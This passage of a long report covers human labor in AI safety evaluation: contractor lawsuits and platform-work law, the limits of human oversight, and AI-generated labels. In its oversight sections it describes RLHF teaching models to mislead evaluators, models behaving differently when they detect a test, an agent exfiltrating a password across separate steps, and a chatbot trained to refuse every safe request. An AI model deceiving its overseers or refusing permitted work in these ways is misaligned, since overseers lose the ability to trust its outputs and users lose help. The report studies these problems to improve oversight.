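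Redwood answered "not applicable" to the question about risks. This is easy to defend as an answer about IRB approval, since the contractors were labeling and writing stories and the researchers were studying a classifier. It is weaker as an answer about risks, because the contractors spent weeks reading about and inventing injuries. Some people would find that unpleasant, even if the danger was probably small. Redwood could have told readers more by saying whether contractors were warned about the content and had the right to stop.

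Later versions of the NeurIPS checklist separate these points better, with questions on what risks participants faced, whether the researchers disclosed them, and whether an IRB or an equivalent body gave approval. The checklist for the main computational linguistics conferences also covers consent. But authors still answer these questions about their own work. NeurIPS accepts a "no" with a reasonable explanation, and reviewers can rarely check whether a warning reached the workers.

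### Lawsuits in the United States

Workers' protections under US labor law depend heavily on whether they are employees. Employees generally have a right to the minimum wage and overtime, and most can claim workers' compensation if the job injures them. Independent contractors usually have none of these protections. Vendors' workers and content moderators have challenged this, and the moderators' cases are the closest precedents for psychological injury.

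| Case | Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| McKinney v. Scale AI | Scale treated employees as independent contractors | $12.5 million settlement with preliminary court approval; Scale denies liability |
| Schuster v. Scale AI | Violent and toxic content caused psychological injuries | No reported ruling on whether it did |
| Young against TikTok | Moderating disturbing videos caused psychological harm | Settled in August 2025 on undisclosed terms |
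| Velez against TikTok | Moderating under strict quotas raised the risk of mental health problems | Sent to arbitration |

Steve McKinney, a former Scale AI worker, filed his class action in San Francisco in December 2024. According to King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, he alleged that Scale took periodic screenshots of workers' computers, cut their pay when tasks ran longer than its estimates, and moved them to lower-paying projects without notice. The settlement covers people who did this work while living in California between December 10, 2020 and February 28, 2026.

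California presumes that a worker is an employee. To show otherwise, the hiring company has to prove all three parts of its "ABC test":

- A: the worker is free from the company's control in doing the work
- B: the work is outside the company's usual business
- C: the worker has an independent business of the same kind

Part B is especially hard for a vendor to satisfy, because selling labeled data is its business. A research laboratory might have a better argument on part B, but detailed instructions, audits and idle-time tracking all look like control under part A. A freelancer with several other clients may satisfy part C, but the laboratory must still satisfy parts A and B.

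King & Siegel, a law firm that represents workers in such cases, sees the payment as a sign that the test is hard for companies like Scale to pass. That may be true, but companies also settle to avoid the cost and uncertainty of a trial. No court decided that Scale's workers were employees, so McKinney's description of the work remains an allegation, and other vendors can still argue that their workers are contractors. The US Department of Labor didn't settle the question either, because it dropped its investigation of Scale AI, according to Gazetteer SF. Disputes over unpaid time can also involve employees. The same article describes a suit by a full-time Scale employee who alleged that the company's time-tracking software ignored meetings and phone calls.

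The psychological claims are further from being resolved. The contractors in Schuster allege depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress, according to National Law Review. They also allege "moral injury", lasting emotional problems that can follow when people act against their own values. This would fit what some red-teamers describe, such as guilt about inventing cruel requests. To win damages, workers normally have to show that the company failed in a duty to them and that the work caused their condition. Proving the cause is difficult when a condition can have several.

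The TikTok cases show that workers may sue the client as well as the vendor. Bloomberg Law's *TikTok Settles Mental Harm Lawsuit From Content Moderator* (2025) reports that Reece Young, who worked for contractors TikTok had hired, sued TikTok and its parent company. Ashley Velez worked for the outsourcing company Telus and had signed an agreement to take disputes to arbitration, a private process outside the courts. Courthouse News reports that TikTok argued this agreement also applied to her claim against TikTok. Young's case was settled and Velez's is in arbitration, so research teams have no public ruling from either on what a client owes a vendor's workers.

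### New rules for platform work

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, presumes that people are employees if a platform controls their work, and puts the burden of disproving this on the company. As Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) explain in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, platforms must also tell workers how automated systems evaluate them, and only a person may decide to suspend or fire someone.

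The directive covers online work as well as taxi driving and deliveries, and it applies to foreign platforms when people do the work in the EU. It covers only platforms that use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. It would probably cover a vendor whose software assigns tasks and tracks performance, but probably not a laboratory that emails instructions to six contractors.

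Member states had until December 2, 2026 to put the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, four of the 27, did so in time, according to Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws that give platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft a day before the deadline, according to Simet and Bacciarelli.

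These delays matter because a directive binds governments, not private companies. An annotator in Germany generally can't rely on it directly in a claim against a vendor, although courts should interpret existing German law in line with it where they can. The EU's Court of Justice can fine countries that implement a directive late, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million over a directive on whistleblowers.

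Haász also mentions a ban on processing data about workers' emotional or psychological state. In the directive, the ban applies to a platform's automated systems. Researchers could therefore still ask red-teamers how they feel, but a platform could not use the answers in the software that decides who gets more work.

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, adopted the first global treaty on platform work on June 12, 2026, by a vote of 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) lists data labeling among the online work the treaty covers. The treaty, the *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026), requires countries to take steps to prevent work-related illness among all platform workers, including the self-employed. It guarantees a minimum wage only to employees, and governments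 only have to consider extending it to others.

Some of the protections may help less than they seem to. Workers may leave a situation they reasonably believe is an "imminent and serious danger" to their life or health, but someone who has read upsetting texts for weeks might struggle to show that the next one is an imminent danger. Workers can also request a written explanation when an automated system makes a decision that seriously affects their access to work. This might not have helped the contractors on OpenAI's projects whose human reviewers had orders not to explain their suspicions of AI use, because the right applies to automated decisions.

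The treaty's requirement to divide responsibility between platforms and intermediaries could be more useful. OpenAI, for example, said it had left pay and mental health care to its vendor, Sama. A country that ratifies the treaty would have to decide who is responsible in any similar case that involves a platform and an intermediary.

The treaty is not yet binding. It takes effect twelve months after the ILO registers two ratifications, so it can't apply anywhere before June 2027, and then only in countries that have ratified it. The United States voted against it.

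### The complaints about Outlier

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects contractors as well as employees. On October 27, 2026, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed five GDPR complaints against Scale AI over its Outlier platform, where freelancers write prompts and rate chatbot answers. Two went to the Austrian regulator and one each to the regulators in France, Italy and the Netherlands. According to Rijo (2026), in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, no single regulator takes the lead because Scale has no main office in the EU.

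Each complaint is on behalf of one worker. It alleges that Outlier let advertising and analytics tools track people while they worked and pass details to companies such as TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook. It also alleges that Outlier made workers go through repeated biometric identity checks, run by the company Persona, and that Scale never answered workers' requests to see their own data. Scale says the claims are unfounded and inaccurate, and that Outlier discloses its practices to workers and requires their consent. No regulator has ruled on the complaints.

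Scale's position may depend largely on whether workers consented freely. European regulators are skeptical of consent when one side has power over the other, as an employer usually does. If workers had to accept advertising trackers to get any tasks, their agreement may not count. Scale's position is much stronger if they could refuse and keep working.

The identity checks have a more obvious purpose, since a vendor needs to know that the person who passed the entry test is the one doing the work. A face scan could also stop people from selling their accounts. The regulators would still have to decide whether Scale needed biometric data for this and how many scans were reasonable. Research teams face a smaller version of the same question if they record keystrokes to catch AI use, because those records are personal data too.

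The claim about unanswered requests should be the easiest to check, because Scale should be able to show the regulators any replies it sent. The GDPR normally gives a company one month to respond, with up to two more for complicated requests.

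## Which safety questions can workers not answer?

A crowdworker who gets a chatbot to explain how to make an illegal drug can see that it complied, but unless she is a chemist, she probably can't tell whether the recipe would work. Many of Anthropic's early red-teamers must have been in this position. Ganguli and colleagues did not know what subjects their crowdworkers understood, so a high success rating for an attack about weapons or drugs may only mean that the answer looked dangerous. They contrast their crowdworkers with the red team for the image generator DALL·E 2, whose members were experts in particular areas.

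Hiring experts helps only partly, because a model can learn to convince the people who judge it, and some failures are too rare for any affordable number of people to find.

### Buying expert judgement

Later projects paid for more expertise, which was expensive and sometimes still not enough. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors looked for mistakes in code that ChatGPT had written. They had a median of five years' Python experience and took about 50 minutes per review, but some lacked knowledge the task needed, such as how a particular library works. At that speed, reviewing 1,000 answers once would take about 830 hours and cost about $83,000, assuming a rate of $100 an hour. The three psychiatrists who rated 360 answers for Jafari and colleagues had the right training, but they often disagreed.

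Having experts do their work once for other people to reuse can be cheaper. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had experts help prepare and verify questions on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, then used the questions to test more than a hundred non-experts. McAleese and colleagues had contractors plant bugs in code and describe each one. Annotators who saw these descriptions agreed more about which reviews of the code were good.

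A safety team could do something similar with chemistry. A chemist could list the steps a recipe can't work without, and ordinary annotators could check whether an answer contains them. The list would only cover methods the chemist had thought of, so if a chatbot described an unusual method that also worked, the annotators would mark it harmless.

### Training that rewards persuasion

RLHF rewards answers that people approve of. If people can't tell whether an answer is right, a model can earn more reward by sounding right, even though nobody intended to teach it that. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by having people judge models' answers from before and after training.

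In one task, the model answered a two-choice question about a long story and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people on Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and gave them the story and three minutes to decide which answer was right. The workers earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one. In the other task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases.

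RLHF barely improved the models' answers on either task, but people approved them 6 to 14 percentage points more often. The table gives error rates before and after training. The story task appears twice because the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and one on general preferences from a public chatbot-comparison site. On the programming task, the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests.

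| Task | Wrong answers that people approved | All judgements that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, specialized reward model | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Stories, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

In the first row, people ended up wrong more than half the time on a question with two answers, which is worse than chance. The trained models made up more convincing evidence for wrong answers and contradicted themselves less. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the few tests that students wrote. People weren't getting careless, since they used the full three minutes on the stories both before and after training, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

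A later replication attempt raises serious doubts about what caused the result. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training software had cut the stories to fewer than 500 tokens, or word pieces. By an AI model's estimate, about 87% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward models received none of the story, so training could teach the model little beyond how to sound right. When the three researchers repeated the original training, their model chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

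They then gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer language model, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. So the original result seems to depend on more than the missing text.

The critics repaired only the story task with the general reward model and did not rerun the human study. They also found that the software had cut off about a third of the programming tasks. A tight limit on program length may have encouraged the dense code that students found hard to read.

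Another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original team. They say that cutting off text is common outside the largest labs, and that they withheld the story from the reward model on purpose because a person with limited time can't check a long source either. The critics object that the original paper never mentioned these choices and presented its training as standard.

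The human results still show that a model can become more convincing to paid evaluators without becoming more accurate, but they are poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. A team can reduce the risk by checking, before it collects labels, that a careful person could tell right answers from wrong ones with the information and time its workers will have.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%. On one set of tests, RLHF also made empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and misleading use of true statements more common. These figures measure ratings and wording, so they don't show whether anyone came to believe something false.

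### Non-experts with a chatbot

A model might be able to help workers judge answers that they can't judge alone. Researchers often test this with a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. They choose a task on which the model is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts check the result at the end.

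In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version at Anthropic. They used multiple-choice questions with known answers, so no expert had to take part. Surge AI supplied ten workers, who were paid at least $20 an hour. Five answered 100 exam questions on many subjects, and the other five answered 100 questions about stories that they had no time to read in full. All ten could question a chatbot in any way they liked.

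| | Exam questions | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Workers alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| Workers with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Workers with the model, weighted vote | 78% | 86% |
| Experts or readers without a time limit | 90% | 94% |

Workers using the model did better than the workers or the model alone, but they also became overconfident. On exam questions where their combined vote implied 99% confidence, they were right only 81% of the time. They also saw the correct answer after each question, an advantage real overseers would lack. The researchers excluded the best worker in each group because both had beaten the model without help, which left only four people per task.

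Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed these data and suggest that much of the gain on exam questions could come from workers relying on their own knowledge when they knew the subject and trusting the chatbot when they didn't. Workers who talked to the chatbot for more than one turn were less likely to be right. This strategy becomes less useful as models improve, because workers know more than the model about fewer subjects.

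Their own experiments used questions that few participants could answer unaided. In the first, 192 people on Prolific each answered four two-choice questions, and the AI was right 75% of the time. Participants scored 55% alone and 71% after talking to it, so they would have done better by always accepting its answer. Reading arguments for both answers first had no significant effect overall, but seemed to help when the AI was wrong.

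The second experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 Upwork freelancers each judged an AI's answers to 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. At $17.50 a question, the judgments cost about $89,000 before bonuses. The freelancers averaged about 74% accuracy, while the AI was again right 75% of the time. Ten other people who did the research without seeing any AI answers averaged 73%, and two of them beat all 106 freelancers.

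The freelancers' research made them more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. Some may have confirmed one true claim in an answer and then trusted the rest. Offering a later group $15 for each correct answer did not prevent this.

One response is to send people only the cases where the model's confidence is low. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), human raters were more accurate than the model in those cases and less accurate elsewhere. This approach saves labor when a model's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, as it was in that study. But people would never check the answers that a model got wrong with high confidence.

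### Debates between two models

In a debate, two models defend opposite answers and a person decides which is right. Researchers hope each model will expose the other's mistakes. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this and related methods on 507 people recruited through Prolific. Participants chose between two statements about a technology most people know little about, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

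Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in the basic debate experiment. It fell from 51.3% to 48.8% when a single adviser argued for an assigned answer. Combining several people's choices after a debate and giving confident people more weight produced the best results, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

These gains are encouraging but uncertain. The percentages for the basic experiment are consistent with a group of 92 people, and in a group that size, a final score of 57.6% is compatible with a true accuracy from about 47% to 68%. The group also started below the 50% expected from guessing. If that was bad luck, its score would tend to rise even if people just guessed again.

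*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a smaller gain. Debates about COVID-19 raised people's accuracy by 6.9%, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%. In earlier experiments that Carro and colleagues review, short debates about stories did not help judges, but debates did better than a single adviser when the debaters could consult a text that the judge couldn't see.

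A single adviser is also a fairly easy method to beat. In most of these experiments, the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time, so trusting it gives 50% accuracy. Trusting the AI in Recchia and colleagues' experiments gave 75%. As of 2025, they knew of no published test in which any such method helped human judges more than showing them the answer a leading model actually preferred.

It is also unclear how long debate would keep working as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study by Engels and colleagues of four kinds of oversight game. Debate did best for a given gap in ability between overseer and model, but every method succeeded less often as the model grew stronger.

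### AI-written critiques

A model can also point out possible flaws and leave the decision to a person. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) had labelers look for flaws in summaries, some of which other labelers had deliberately made misleading. Labelers who saw eight AI-written criticisms found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for those without help. The share of the labelers' own criticisms that were valid hardly changed (71% against 73%), so they were not just accepting every AI-written criticism.

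Even with help, the labelers missed more than half of the planted flaws. The models also seemed to detect more bad answers than they could explain, and a person who relies on written criticisms can't use what the model leaves out.

By 2024, AI critics were better at finding bugs in code than many of the people they were supposed to help. McAleese and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to review code. It caught far more planted bugs than experienced contractors did, even though the contractors who planted the bugs tried to pick ones that an AI critic sometimes missed. CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who edited its reviews caught about as many real bugs as it did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

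Both experiments count flaws that somebody had planted or already found. They can't show how many flaws the person and the critic both missed.

### Failures too rare to count

Some failures would be unacceptable even if they happened once in a million answers. Suppose a model fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

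(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Ruling out a failure rate above one in a million takes about three million correctly labeled trials with no failures. At a minute each, reading them would take 50,000 hours and cost $1 million at $20 an hour. Even if the classifier had missed nothing, Redwood's random test set of about 100,000 stories could only have shown that the failure rate was below about 3 in 100,000.

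A very low rate of labeling errors can ruin the measurement. The table gives the expected results for three million answers if annotators catch every real failure but wrongly flag 0.1% of good answers.

| True failure rate | Real failures | False alarms | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 | 3,000 | 3,003 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 30 | 3,000 | 3,030 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 300 | 3,000 | 3,300 |

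Chance typically moves the total by about 55 in either direction, so nobody could tell the first two models apart, although one fails ten times as often. An error rate of 0.1% is also optimistic, since Redwood's annotators disagreed about 0.4% of ordinary stories even though their task was fairly clear.

False alarms are the easier mistake to fix. A staff member who spends five minutes on each of 3,000 flagged answers needs 250 hours. Finding the failures that annotators missed would mean reading the other answers again. If annotators catch a share t of real failures, a clean record only supports a limit of

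p ≈ 3 / (n × t)

If workers catch only half of the failures they see (t = 50%), the team needs six million trials instead of three million. If every worker misses a certain kind of failure, t is zero for that kind, and no number of labels will help.

It is also hard for workers to stay alert for rare failures. A worker who reads 500 answers a day would see a one-in-a-million failure about once every eight years. Gold items can keep her alert and give an estimate of t, but only for failures that resemble the planted ones.

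The limit also applies only to the kind of input tested, so three million ordinary questions are little evidence of what a determined attacker could do. The count has to start again when the model changes. Even a failure rate of one in a million can be too high, since it would mean 100 failures a day at 100 million conversations a day.

### Hidden intentions and long tasks

An annotator can judge what a model did, but a question about its intentions concerns what it would do in other circumstances. Two models might both refuse to help with a fraud, one because it would always refuse and the other because it has worked out that someone is testing it. Their answers could be identical, so even a perfect annotator would give both the same label, no matter how many of these answers they labeled.

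Talking to a model may not show workers whether it is trying to deceive them. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, people who corrected the AI's mistakes often did so by getting it to contradict itself. A capable model that meant to deceive would avoid such contradictions. The researchers also worry that people asked whether an impressive model is trustworthy may expect the answer to be yes and look for evidence that confirms it.

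Tools that examine a model's internal activity could help, but they are hard to validate. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that was nearly perfect on a model other researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on their own misleading model. A tool's success at finding deliberately trained deception is therefore weak evidence that it will find deception that arises unintentionally.

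Long agent tasks also contain far more to read. If an agent takes 500 actions on a task and an annotator needs 30 seconds to check each one, checking a single task takes more than four hours. To rule out a rate above one harmful action in a million, or about one in every 2,000 tasks, the team would need to check 6,000 tasks and find no harmful actions. That would take 25,000 hours.

Annotators who check each action separately can also miss harm that comes from a combination of actions. An agent might copy a password into a log file at step 40 while fixing a fault, then send the log to an outside server at step 310. An annotator who saw only one of these steps could reasonably approve it.

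### Splitting a hard judgement into parts

Many hard judgements can be broken into smaller ones that people or programs can check. For the agent with the password, a team could ask which files contained secrets and which left the computer. Comparing the two lists reveals the leak without anyone reading all 500 steps. Saunders and colleagues make a similar argument for critiques, since it is easier to confirm a bug someone has pointed out than to find it.

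There is some evidence that this works. Sparrow's annotators agreed more about single rules than about harm in general. In Bowman and colleagues' experiment, workers found it useful to ask the chatbot about each possible answer separately, or to ask for a quotation they could look up in the story.

But Recchia and colleagues tested a form of splitting and found no benefit. Half of their 106 freelancers received a list of AI-written questions to research, such as what a particular Lojban word means. Freelancers with the list scored 73%, compared with 74% for those without it. Experts thought only about 40% of the questions were likely to help a non-expert, so better questions might have worked. The researchers also had software split answers into separate facts and check each one online, but this was no more accurate than asking a model directly.

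Splitting a question into parts can require expertise that the workers lack. If the model under test chooses the parts, it may leave out the one that matters. Errors also accumulate, so if a conclusion depends on 20 separate checks that are each 99% reliable, the chance that all 20 are right is only 82%. Splitting therefore works best when there are few parts or a program can check them, and when a harmful action leaves a record.

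Even some questions about intentions can be turned into questions that annotators can answer. To test whether a model would cheat if nobody were watching, a team can give it the same task twice, once with obvious monitoring and once with apparently none, and have annotators mark whether it cheated each time. A large difference in cheating rates over many such pairs would be strong evidence of a problem. Finding no difference would be much weaker evidence that there isn't one, because the model might have recognized both versions as tests.

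## How much of this work has AI taken over?

Once a team has split a safety judgement into simple questions, a language model can often answer them in place of an annotator. AI now produces many of the labels and attacks that crowdworkers supplied for the early projects. People still write the rules, check the results, and handle the cases that the rules don't settle.

### Sixteen principles instead of harmlessness labels

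In December 2022, four months after it released its crowdworkers' attacks, Anthropic published a method that needs no human harmlessness labels. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes the method's two stages, both based on 16 written principles.

In the first stage, a chatbot trained only to be helpful answers a harmful request, usually in a harmful way. Four times per request, the software picks a principle at random and prompts the chatbot to criticize its answer and rewrite it. The researchers then train a model to imitate the rewritten answers.

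In the second stage, that model writes two answers to each harmful request, and another model judges which is better under a randomly chosen principle. Under one principle, the better answer is the one a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The judge gives a probability instead of picking one answer, so if it puts 70% on answer A, the reward model learns that A is only somewhat better. Probabilities worked much better than all-or-nothing labels. When the judge wrote out its reasoning first, its probabilities became too extreme, and the researchers had to keep them between 40% and 60%. The rest of the training is the same as in RLHF.

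The method needed no human harmlessness labels but still needed a lot of human work. The reward model learned from 182,831 AI comparisons about harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, so people supplied 43% of the comparisons. People had also written 42,496 of the harmful prompts, which a model used as examples to write 140,335 more. Crowdworkers made another 18,409 comparisons to test the finished chatbots.

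In those tests, workers found the chatbot trained on AI labels less harmful than one trained on human labels. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the human labels, because Anthropic told the testers to prefer answers that explained an objection over evasive ones. The workers who had earlier supplied the human labels received no such instruction, and their labels probably rewarded evasiveness. Some of the improvement therefore came from better instructions, which human labelers could have followed too.

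### OpenAI's rules and 518 labeled answers

A principle like "choose the less harmful answer" leaves a great deal to the judge. OpenAI wanted tighter control. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, broke the desired behavior into yes-or-no statements, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticizes the user's request". A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true of an answer, and the results adjust the score from an ordinary reward model:

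total reward = reward model's score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Each φ is a number based on those probabilities, and each w is a weight. To set the weights, the researchers had a model write good and bad answers on purpose, so they already knew how each set should rank. Fitting the weights took a couple of minutes on a laptop.

The human labels for this method came from the researchers, who marked 518 answers to check and improve the questions they put to the grading model. For comparison, experienced annotators rated four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts, or roughly 27,000 answers. The researchers then compared three chatbots on 353 prompts without knowing which one had written each answer.

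| Training data | Answers free of disallowed content | Safe requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% |
| With rules and an AI grader | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Mu and colleagues combine the two columns into one score, which is 97.1 for the rules and 91.7 for the human labels. But the chatbot with no safety data scores 95.8, so preventing the last few harmful answers raises the score very little. A team that cares most about preventing those answers would choose the human labels, despite the extra refusals.

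The first attempt with human labels had produced a chatbot that refused every safe request in the test set. Annotators had been asked for varied answers, but only a third of the safe requests came with a refusal marked as a bad answer. The reward model therefore scored refusals almost as highly as helpful replies. The researchers fixed this by adding refusals to the data from a list of about 50. With rules, they could have changed the reward directly, without collecting or repairing any labels.

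The rules could replace only a small part of the human labeling, because human safety labels made up about 1% of the reward model's data. The other 99% were human judgements of helpfulness, which the new method still used. The method also relied on an existing moderation model to find suitable prompts.

### Grading by program

Some training now uses short programs instead of a judge to grade answers. For OpenAI's IH-Challenge in 2026, Guo and colleagues had a language model write each task, along with a grading program and sample answers that should pass or fail. Software discarded any program that graded the samples incorrectly. People reviewed the rest, because a program can grade the samples correctly and still be faulty. The researchers excluded jailbreaks because no simple program can decide whether an answer is harmful. After the model was trained, paid workers attacked it.

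Developers don't publish enough, even in their system cards, to show what share of their safety labels now comes from AI.

### Do AI labels match people's?

How much of this work AI has taken over depends heavily on the question being judged. OpenAI's automatic labels usually matched its annotators' labels on whether a chatbot should comply with a request, refuse it firmly or decline gently. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a test of how AI that acts in the physical world responds to risks, compared AI judges with two human experts. GPT-5 came closest to the experts. In one part of the test, it accepted three of the 51 responses the experts had failed (5.9%).

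*Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) found much weaker agreement in a small pilot on language meant to steer a model. An AI judge matched the human label for safety risk on 72.2% of items, less than the 79.6% it would have matched by giving every item the most common label. It matched none of the 11 labels that named a risk, even though its instructions described the behavior to expect. One person wrote the items and supplied all the human labels, so some of the mismatches could be that person's mistakes.

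Oesterling and colleagues had five AI models label answers about drugs and weapons from BeaverTails, and every pair of models gave conflicting labels to between 10% and 20% of the answers.

| Study | Labels compared | Items | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mu and colleagues | Automatic labels and annotators | About 6,750 prompts | About 88% (kappa about 0.79) |
| *EmbodiSafety* | GPT-5 and two experts' consensus | 300 and 100 responses | Highest of the AI judges |
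| *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* | AI judge and one author | 54 | 72.2% (kappa 0.14) |
| Oesterling and colleagues | Pairs of five AI models | Drugs and weapons answers | 80–90% |

The kappa for OpenAI is an estimate from the published totals. The BeaverTails result partly reflects vague instructions, because the dataset labels answers only as safe or unsafe and gives no detailed guidelines. The models were also fairly weak. Three had no more than eight billion parameters, and the best was GPT-4o. Today's models might agree more, though that wouldn't necessarily make them more accurate.

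### Agreeing on the wrong answer

If two annotators give an answer opposite labels, one of them must be wrong, assuming there is a right label. A 15% conflict rate therefore means that their average error rate is at least 7.5%. A low conflict rate doesn't guarantee a low error rate, because both annotators can give the same wrong label.

Suppose three AI judges are each wrong about 10% of answers. If their mistakes are independent, any two of them agree 82% of the time, and a majority vote is wrong on only 2.8% of answers. Now suppose each judge is still wrong on 10% of answers, but all three misjudge the same 8%, perhaps because these give dangerous advice in a responsible tone, and their other mistakes are independent. Any two judges now agree 96% of the time, but the majority vote is wrong on 8.1% of answers, almost three times as many as before.

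AI judges are likely to share mistakes like this because they learn from much of the same text, and developers often train one model on another's output. They may also receive the same flawed instructions. People share mistakes too. Some of OpenAI's annotators preferred answers about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline, which doesn't help someone in another country. But a team can hire an annotator in Kenya or Korea who would notice the problem, whereas a second AI judge may make the same mistake as the first.

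Mu and colleagues reused the yes-or-no questions from training in their automatic test, so they also risked judging a chatbot with the grader that had trained it. Their blind comparison by researchers therefore matters, even though it covered only 353 prompts.

### People check the examples, models label the rest

Mixed projects use people where their labels affect the most data. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million for training. Their first stage covered about a million pairs in eight rounds:

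1. People verify a small set of pairs, using search engines and AI tools but making the final decision themselves.
2. The team trains a reward model on AI-labeled pairs and tests it on the human-verified ones.
3. Software looks for unlabeled pairs similar to those the reward model got wrong or was unsure about.
4. Several AI models label these new pairs, with similar human-verified pairs as examples.

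For each pair that the reward model gets wrong, the software looks for up to eight similar ones. It looks for four if the reward model is right with 60% confidence, and only one at 90%. Most of the new labels therefore go to the kinds of pairs the reward model is weak on. In the second stage, models sorted the remaining tens of millions of pairs without further human work.

An experiment on the first round tested what the people contributed. Filtering new data with AI alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could easily be chance, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3 points. Giving the AI models human-verified examples increased the gain from AI filtering by 0.9 points.

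A second experiment suggests that this advantage for people depended on their tools. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the score by just 0.4 points. With AI-written notes on what a good answer needed, they improved it by 1.1, and with search engines and AI assistants as well, by 3.2. The useful labels came from people who had good tools and followed a strict procedure. Liu and colleagues studied general preferences, so the gains might differ for safety data, and newer AI judges might do better alone.

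### Choosing between research proposals

AI judgement is weakest on tasks whose rules nobody can write down. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

At first, the researchers agreed only 53% of the time, barely above chance. After discussion, they agreed on 68% of the judgements they felt strongly about. Keeping only the 92 pairs with a gap of at least two points raised the estimate to 77%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choice on 60% of these pairs, and the worst on about 41%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

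With only 92 pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten points, so the ranking of the models means little. The gap between 60% and 77% is more convincing, particularly as no other model came closer. But the test measures agreement with researchers, so a model with better judgement than theirs would lose points for disagreeing, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked. A reader of the *TASTE* post on LessWrong also objected that people seem to have spent only about ten minutes per proposal, while the model used little reasoning and could not search the web.

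Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how closely each one kept to the question.

### What vendors sell now

Vendors have moved toward the parts of the job that AI does badly. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) names Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 among the companies that supply programmers, lawyers, investment bankers and journalists to AI developers, at rates that reach $150 an hour or more. These experts write rubrics, review other people's work and look for tasks the newest models fail.

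A model can apply an expert's rubric again and again, roughly as it could with OpenAI's yes-or-no statements about refusals. Suppose a doctor who earns $150 an hour spends two hours writing a rubric, and a model uses it to grade 10,000 answers. Her time costs three cents per answer, compared with $7.50 if she spent three minutes reading each one herself. This makes a high hourly wage affordable, but any mistake in the rubric affects all 10,000 grades.

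### Has human labor moved or shrunk?

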